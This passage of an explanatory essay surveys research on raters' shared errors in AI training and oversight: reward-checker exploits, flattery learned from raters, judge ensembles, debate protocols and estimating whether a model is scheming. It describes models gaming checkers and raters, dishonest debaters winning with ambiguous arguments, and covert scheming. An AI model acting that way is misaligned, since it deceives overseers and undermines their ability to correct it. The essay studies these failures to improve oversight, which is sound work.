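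Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the reward rose with it. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain models in the other two setups, but they found that about a third of the prompts in the programming task were also cut off.

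Wen's figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people. The story experiments come closer to testing what happens when neither the model nor its reward has access to the truth, so the model can learn little except persuasion. Developers could face that situation on tasks that nobody can check. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and say it has occurred in deployed systems, but they stress that optimizing for users' feedback differs from optimizing for paid raters' judgments.

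### More judges against a longer search

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how well averaging several AI judges protects against selection on errors. They split each judge's error on an answer into a common part, c, and an independent part, u. As with human raters, averaging shrinks only the independent part. For J judges,

average disagreement = (variance of u) × (J − 1) / J

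This formula doesn't contain c at all, so the amount of disagreement gives no information about the common error.

A second result lets a team weigh more judges against a longer search. If v is the variance of the average error and the search covers K answers, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v × ln K) on average, apart from any constant error. Suppose c and u each have a variance of 1. One judge (v = 2) choosing among 100 answers has a limit of 4.3 points, and so does an infinite panel (v = 1) choosing among 10,000. The longer search has used up everything gained by adding judges. (This is an upper limit for errors without extreme outliers, not a forecast.)

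In a small test, five AI judges scored 32 attempts by a very weak model at each of 120 school mathematics problems. Selecting attempts by the judges' average score yielded a correct one on 10 percent of the problems, compared with about 7 percent for a typical single judge. At least one of the 32 attempts was correct on about 37 percent of the problems. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat a simple average.

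AI judges may provide evidence beyond their scores. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that activity inside the models can reveal some of their shared errors, but not those that are internally consistent. Nobody can inspect human raters this way.

Working conditions may also cause shared errors that agreement checks would miss. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long periods of stressful work could change what raters prefer. Suppose rested raters choose an emotionally soothing answer 45 percent of the time and strained raters choose it 60 percent of the time. If strained raters supply 70 percent of the labels, raters choose the soothing answer 55.5 percent of the time overall, and the reward model learns the strained raters' preference.

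If strain shifted raters' judgments in both directions at random, the errors would mostly cancel, like other occasion noise, but errors from a lasting shift in one direction would not. The idea is plausible but untested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no new rater data, and they note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling rather than preference comparisons. They propose an audit and make no claim about how any existing model was trained.

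### How serious is the problem?

In a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns faithfully from their feedback will learn those errors too, and he concluded that a system that perfectly maximized their ratings would kill the raters.

One reply to Yudkowsky is that neural networks can learn from very noisy labels, which is reassuring about random errors but not about the predictable ones that worry him. Networks can learn to recognize handwritten digits even with 20 random labels for every correct one. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, each digit gets two, and the correct label gives the right digit a third. But if all 20 wrong labels on pictures of a 7 were "1", the network would learn to call a 7 a 1.

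Only some systematic errors are useful to the model. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic reward checkers, such as programs that compare a model's answer with an answer key. They conclude that the damage depends less on how often a checker is wrong than on whether the model can learn to trigger its mistakes.

Random errors mostly slowed learning. In one study, a model scored 72.0 percent on a mathematics test after researchers flipped the rewards for 40 percent of the questions, compared with 75.9 percent without flips. But training collapsed for another model with 30 percent flipped.

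Errors that a model could trigger did much more damage. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) in which a checker for simple arithmetic tasks wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent when the checker made no mistakes. When the checker wrongly accepted these answers only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit the error. A checker's overall error rate was therefore a poor predictor of the damage.

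Gupta and Joshi write that systematic errors the model cannot exploit "behave much like noise". For example, weak tests for certain programming tasks accepted some incorrect programs, which raised the reward during training by about 8 points but didn't change accuracy on new tasks. Such errors can still lower accuracy, which fell by 1.5 points when researchers replaced 10 percent of the answer key with a model's own wrong answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of it.

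The same distinction probably applies to human raters. If they all misremember the date of a treaty, a model may learn the wrong date, but it can't use that mistake to raise its score on a question about cooking. If they all favor a confident tone, the model can use that tone to raise its score on almost any question. A team that only counts its raters' shared errors would miss this difference.

The review covers automatic checkers, mostly for mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. It is therefore weaker evidence about how models respond to human judgments of advice or research.

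Yudkowsky's first claim, that models learn raters' predictable errors, has good support from theory and some from practice. His conclusion about perfect maximization goes far beyond what these experiments show. Developers can limit training pressure or stop early, but they also need to notice when something has gone wrong. OpenAI withdrew its update within days because the flattery was obvious in use, but users would be much slower to report an error that they shared with the raters.

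## Reducing errors that raters share

To reduce an error that raters share, a team can change who the raters are, what they know, what they are asked, or how their answers become a label.

### Adding people whose errors differ

Suppose a team's usual raters, group A, overrate a polished answer by 2 points. The team recruits a second group, B, to fill half of each ten-person panel. Each rater has a noise variance of 4, so the average of ten scores has a noise variance of 0.4. The table gives the expected squared error of each panel.

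| Group B's shared error | Ten raters from A | Five from each group | Ten raters from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points too low | 4.4 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| 1 point too high | 4.4 | 2.65 | 1.4 |

In the first row, the two groups' errors cancel, and the mixed panel does far better than either group alone. In the second row, B's raters also overrate the answer, but by less. Adding them to the panel helps, but using B alone would work better. The team therefore needs to know the direction of B's errors, which it can estimate from gold outputs. Recruiting people of different ages and politics may not be enough, since raters' traits explained only 2.3 percent of the variance in the PluriHarms scores.

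Opposite errors don't cancel as neatly in votes. If 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B call a dangerous answer safe, a large panel drawn equally from both splits about evenly. The team still doesn't have the right verdict, but it knows to check an answer that a panel from group A alone would have passed.

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, generally shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This screens out notes that appeal to only one side, but not notes that wrongly persuade everyone. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) suggests having AIs argue for and against a note, so that raters rely less on how persuasive it sounds.

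There is little direct evidence on diverse panels of people who judge AI outputs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic. Judges read two AIs debating a little-known technology and decided which of two statements about it was true. When the researchers combined judges' answers in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. But judges working alone in another group gained almost as much, from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, so most of the improvement probably came from the debate rather than the vote.

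Letting raters discuss their judgments can increase the errors they share. Carro and colleagues, who also used language models as judges, report that in discussions among similar judges, those in the minority abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. In diverse panels, those in the minority abandoned wrong answers more often.

### People and AI on the same panel

If the current raters are all people, the judge whose errors differ most from theirs may be an AI, and vice versa. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues gave 416 people nearly 4,000 questions about matters such as deception, unsafe plans by AI agents and factual accuracy. Committees of three people were right 62.5 percent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3 percent of the time. On 12.7 percent of the questions, the committee was right and Sonnet was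 wrong. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78 percent of the time.

People's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with models' errors, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini. By the formula for the effective number of raters, a committee and a model together count as 1.42 independent votes, while the two models together count as 1.25.

It is hard to know which of the two answers to believe. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of choosing between them, mostly based on how confident each source was. Even when they picked the best rule for each setup after seeing the test results, combining the sources averaged 0.3 points worse than using the better source alone.

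In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind combined human and AI judgments on a single task, checking 1,918 factual sentences written by Gemini. Their AI checker was right 87.7 percent of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 80.6 percent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

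This arrangement works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that on three tests of spotting deception, GPT-5-mini's confidence did not predict whether it was right. A person would never review the AI's confident mistakes, and those may be the mistakes that most need review.

### Giving raters evidence

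Raters often share an error because they see the same persuasive answer and lack the same fact. Supplying that fact can help all of them. That might mean running a test on code or showing a source for a factual claim. But tests help only with what they cover. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, some wrong programs passed every test that evaluators wrote.

Jain and colleagues compared nine ways of showing raters an AI fact-checker's work, from bare search results to the full reasoning, verdict and confidence. Showing search results and quoted evidence without the AI's opinion worked best. On sentences the AI had judged correctly, this raised raters' accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent. On sentences the AI had judged wrongly, accuracy was 64.0 percent with the evidence and 61.5 percent without it, so the evidence did no detectable harm.

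Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at 86 percent. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help. The extra information mainly made raters agree with the AI.

When people assisted by evidence handled the low-confidence sentences, overall accuracy rose from 89.3 to 91.3 percent. But in a later round, when the raters had more practice and the average unassisted rater's accuracy had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent, the evidence no longer helped, and showing raters everything, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A team that adopts such a tool should therefore keep some raters working without it, so that the team can tell when the tool stops helping.

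Evidence also fails to help raters if it leads them toward the wrong answer, as with the AI-written research questions in the study by Recchia and colleagues.

Shi and colleagues tested two more ambitious kinds of help. In one, Sonnet gave up to three possible answers, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts and suggested answers to the parts where its confidence was high. The table compares committees with and without help, separately for questions the assisting model got wrong and right on its own.

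| Help | Accuracy without help when the AI was wrong | With help when the AI was wrong | Change when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three possible answers | 36.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Task split into parts | 36.2% | 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5 percent without help, 61.7 percent with the possible answers and 64.5 percent with the split task. Someone tracking only that figure would not have seen that people were correcting far fewer of the AI's mistakes. Their accuracy at recognizing detailed unsafe plans by AI agents also fell, from 89.7 percent to 81.2 and 84.9 percent respectively.

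The researchers didn't randomize who got help, so some of these differences may come from the raters rather than the help. But results on a dataset about lying suggest that the AI's errors were convincing in themselves. When Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another on its list was right, only 11 percent of the people who chose from the list picked the right one. They weren't simply deferring to Sonnet's first choice, because the list was in random order and the ranking was hidden.

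### Critiques and first judgments

An AI can also list possible problems in an output and leave the judgment to the rater. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested such critiques at OpenAI with CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4 that they trained to find errors in code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught substantially more of them than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

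Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more complete reviews than reviewers working alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they seem to have helped mainly by removing false alarms.

Newer critics are surely better than CriticGPT, but they could fail in the same two ways. A bug the critic invents can mislead every reviewer who reads about it. If reviewers mostly edit the critic's list, a bug the critic misses is likely to be absent from all their reviews.

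A simple precaution is to have raters record a judgment before they see the AI's. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people relied less on wrong AI advice with designs that made them think first, including this one, than with designs that only showed an explanation. Participants liked the most effective designs least. The precaution isn't sufficient by itself, since Recchia's participants also gave a first judgment and still ended up no more accurate than the model.

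Having raters judge each output before and after they see the AI's input cannot remove an error they would have made without the AI. But the team can compare each person's two judgments to measure how far the AI moved them and, on gold outputs, whether it moved them toward the correct judgment.

### Splitting a hard question

A rater who can't tell whether a research plan is sound may still be able to check whether the dataset exists, whether it is large enough and whether the proposed test measures the stated outcome. Smaller questions make it less likely that one general impression will mislead all the raters. But mistakes accumulate across the questions. If a conclusion needs ten parts to be right, and raters have a 95 percent chance of getting each part right, independent of the others, they will get all ten right only about 60 percent of the time.

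Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split questions into an average of nine parts. It answered the parts it was confident about, passed about a fifth to people, and combined the answers. They tried this on the questions where the AI was least confident. Accuracy rose by 10 points on factual questions that required a web search, 25 points on questions about long stories, and 18 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. It fell by 42 points on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. These figures are rough because the test had only 122 questions from eight datasets.

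Splitting the question didn't help on the three deception datasets. Raters were supposed to decide whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, but GPT-5-mini split the question into parts about the conversation's topic, such as the gardening advice it contained. None of the parts were about the AI's behavior, so raters could answer every part correctly and still miss the deception.

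In the version that Shi and colleagues tested, the model had to explain how each part related to the overall question. But on a dataset about cultural knowledge, the model had already filled in 96 percent of the parts. In most sessions the person had nothing left to answer, so raters were again mostly reviewing an AI's work.

### Correcting the labels afterwards

A team that has measured an error can try to subtract it. In the earlier example, a bonus of 1.0 for confident tone let the worse answer win 62 percent of comparisons. Subtracting the bonus gives the correct figure of 38 percent.

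Chatbot Arena corrects people's votes in this way and publishes rankings that adjust for length and formatting. The right amount to subtract is hard to measure. An estimate from ordinary votes can take away credit that a long answer deserves for its content. A randomized test avoids that problem, but its average may not fit every case. If a confident tone adds 1.0 to the ratings of medical answers and nothing to those of legal ones, subtracting the average of 0.5 removes only half the medical error and penalizes every confident legal answer. Training can also push a model toward a feature that nobody has measured, such as flattery.

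Another approach uses a small set of trusted labels to correct a large set of doubtful ones. Suppose that for a certain kind of answer, raters approve 30 percent of the bad ones and reject 10 percent of the good ones. If they approve 60 percent overall, the true share of good answers is

(0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.10) = 0.50

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate these two error rates separately for each answer in *CleanRM*. They train a model to set the rates so that the corrected labels resemble the trusted ones on similar answers, then use the rates to adjust the reward model's training. With 5 percent of the training labels set aside as trusted, the reward model explained 80 percent of the variance in the true labels on a safety dataset, up from 65 percent. CleanRM beat 20 other methods for handling noisy labels on this measure, on all three datasets tested.

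The researchers created the wrong labels themselves by flipping correct ones, so the result doesn't show that the method can correct real people's errors. The method is also unreliable when a shared error is most serious. If raters approve 90 percent of bad polished answers and 95 percent of good ones, the method divides by 1 − 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.05, which makes any inaccuracy in the observed share 20 times as large. If they approve bad answers more often than good ones, the denominator is negative, which the method assumes never happens. The trusted labels can also come only from outputs that someone can check.

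Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to model the bias directly. One of their examples is the Linda problem, in which most people judge that a politically active woman is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. An AI judge estimates the probability D that a preference reflects such a bias, and training gives the preference a weight of

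1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the probability at which the weight falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a preference that is 90 percent likely to be biased gets a weight of 0.02, and one that is 10 percent likely gets 0.98.

The researchers simulated the biased labels by taking questions with known answers and marking the biased answer as preferred in three labels out of four. Before any training, a small language model chose the right answer 42.4 percent of the time. Ordinary training on these labels lowered that to 1.8 percent, while training with the weights raised it to 67.6 percent.

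Results depended on whether the AI judge could recognize the bias. The weights improved the trained model's accuracy by over 80 points for the 21 kinds of bias the judge detected with more than 85 percent accuracy, but by at most 1 point for the four it could barely detect. This method won't help if the judge shares the raters' bias. If the judge can reliably spot the biased answer in a pair, a team might do just as well to let it choose the label.

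The "surprisingly popular" vote, which Prelec's team tested, doesn't require trusted labels or a suspicion about which bias raters share. Raters vote and also predict how the group will vote, and the answer that gets more votes than predicted wins. Suppose 70 of 100 reviewers call a code change safe, but the group's average prediction was 85. "Unsafe" wins because it got 30 votes when reviewers expected 15. Probably some reviewers found a flaw and expected most of their colleagues to miss it.

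The method beat a majority vote on the questions Prelec's team used, but it could easily fail on AI outputs. If 30 reviewers share an unfounded suspicion that they know is unusual, the votes and predictions could look the same as in the example, and the method would pick the wrong answer.

### Debate before a human judge

Debate changes the information raters see and the question they answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides who won. Each AI has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and the judge may only have to settle the specific point they disagree on. The proposal rests on the hope that lies are easier to refute than to defend.

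Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared debate with a single AI adviser in a study of 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Participants judged claims about the disease after questioning either two debating AIs or the adviser. The adviser argued for a randomly assigned answer, so it was wrong about half the time. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with the adviser.

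People with mainstream views did 15 points better after a debate than after talking to the adviser. For skeptics the difference was about 5 points and could have been chance, though their accuracy rose under both methods. Only 39.5 percent of mainstream judges who first answered correctly kept their answer when the adviser argued against it. The single adviser was therefore a weak baseline, and debate's 7-point gain over people's own first judgments is a better guide to its value.

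Carro and colleagues report a larger gain from debate, 16 points, and none from a single adviser. However, the percentages match groups of only 92 and 80 people. The 92 debate judges reached 57.6 percent accuracy, with a margin of error of about 10 points. That isn't clearly better than chance, or than the 48.8 percent in the adviser group, which started about 10 points above the debate group. When the researchers asked a different question about the same technology after the debate, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

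Short debates may help less. Jain and colleagues tested a version in which raters saw one AI argument for each verdict. These raters were no more accurate than people without help, whether or not the AI's own verdict was right.

A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. If judges trust confidently stated statistics, for example, a debater can build its case on them. AISI notes that in early experiments with humans, dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were too hard to find.

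### Irving's allowance for human error

In 2025 Irving, by then at the UK's AI Security Institute, proposed a form of debate designed for judges who make systematic mistakes. His post for UK AISI starts from the assumption that people get at most a small fraction of questions wrong, though nobody knows which ones. If that fraction is 1 percent, the debate works like this:

1. One AI, Alice, argues that a claim is true. Another, Bob, argues that it is false.
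2. Bob chooses a rule that marks certain questions. The rule may cover no more than 1 percent of them.
3. The debate breaks the claim into smaller questions, and people answer some of these.
4. Whenever the debate reaches a question that Bob has marked, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.
5. Alice wins only if her argument still holds.

If the claim is false, Bob can use his allowance to correct the mistakes people make, so Alice can't win by relying on them. If the claim is true, Alice needs an argument that doesn't depend on a few human answers. Suppose there are 10,000 possible questions, so Bob can overwrite 100. If Alice's whole case rests on one question, he can overwrite that answer and win, even if people had it right. If she has 150 arguments that share no questions, each enough to prove the claim, at least 50 will survive.

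Bob's rule could be far too long to write down, so Irving instead asks a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, about each question as it comes up. The protocol resets Cliff after every question and tests it on a sample to check that it doesn't mark too many questions. But Cliff would have to work out much of the strategy in advance, which Irving says could be very hard.

Irving also points out a gap in the central assumption. People might be wrong on 1 percent of the questions they normally face, but the debaters influence which questions come up. If the debaters steer toward strange questions within that 1 percent, people could be wrong every time. Researchers can see which questions trained debaters ask, but they would then have to assume that people are usually right about those questions, which is much harder to justify.

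In a comment on the post, the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could determine the fraction. Many of the questions people would have to answer have no known correct answer to check theirs against.

The reply suggests that, in some cases, teams of experts with more time can produce better answers, which give a rough estimate of how often ordinary judges are wrong. Otherwise, developers could raise Bob's allowance until the AI can no longer make progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. By the reply's own account, this second option "isn't amazing". It would show developers how much human error the method can guard against while still letting the AI do useful work, but the actual amount of error could be higher.

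The comments also raise the opposite worry, that too large an allowance would make the method safe but useless. The questions relevant to any one claim may be a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob could overwrite every answer that matters, and Alice would lose even when she is right.

### When the evidence fails together

Irving also co-wrote *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, in which Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt whether present methods can handle one of the most important uses of oversight. They consider a plan in which AI systems do the research needed to show that the next, more capable system is safe. Somebody then has to combine that research into an estimate of the probability that the new system is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues its own goals.

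Much of this research is hard to check because people make systematic errors in judging it. Researchers can't safely give a dangerous system the chance to do serious harm, so they have to judge how much an indirect test reveals. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if each study is sound on its own, errors are likely to be correlated across studies, because the AIs that produce the studies share training data, the people who review them share biases, and the studies often share methods and assumptions.

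Suppose a team initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a new model is scheming, and ten studies each test it. A harmless model passes every test, and a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1 percent.

Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. There is a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every test. The probability that a scheming model passes all ten is then

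0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 = 0.101

and the chance that the model is scheming, given ten passes, is 0.101 / 1.101, or about 9.2 percent. Ninety more studies based on the same theory would reduce it only to 9.1 percent.

According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing forms of debate and task-splitting don't handle this well. Debate, for example, treats a claim as a chain of deductions, so if each step is right, the conclusion follows. Here each part yields a probability, and the overall answer depends on how those probabilities are related. People could judge all ten studies correctly and still be overconfident by a factor of about 90 if they treated the studies as independent. Experts will also still disagree about some of the parts.

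Relying on a few key studies would make the evidence easier to combine, but the result would depend on who chose the studies. The paper suggests borrowing a method from safety engineering, where analysts draw networks that show which pieces of evidence depend on each other. But analysts can include only the connections they know about, so they would leave out a shared assumption that nobody has noticed.

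This is an argument about future research, not an experimental result. Its authors say it is unclear whether existing methods would work, and they propose testing new ones on completed research projects that the AI hasn't seen and on tasks that experts can check but non-experts can't.
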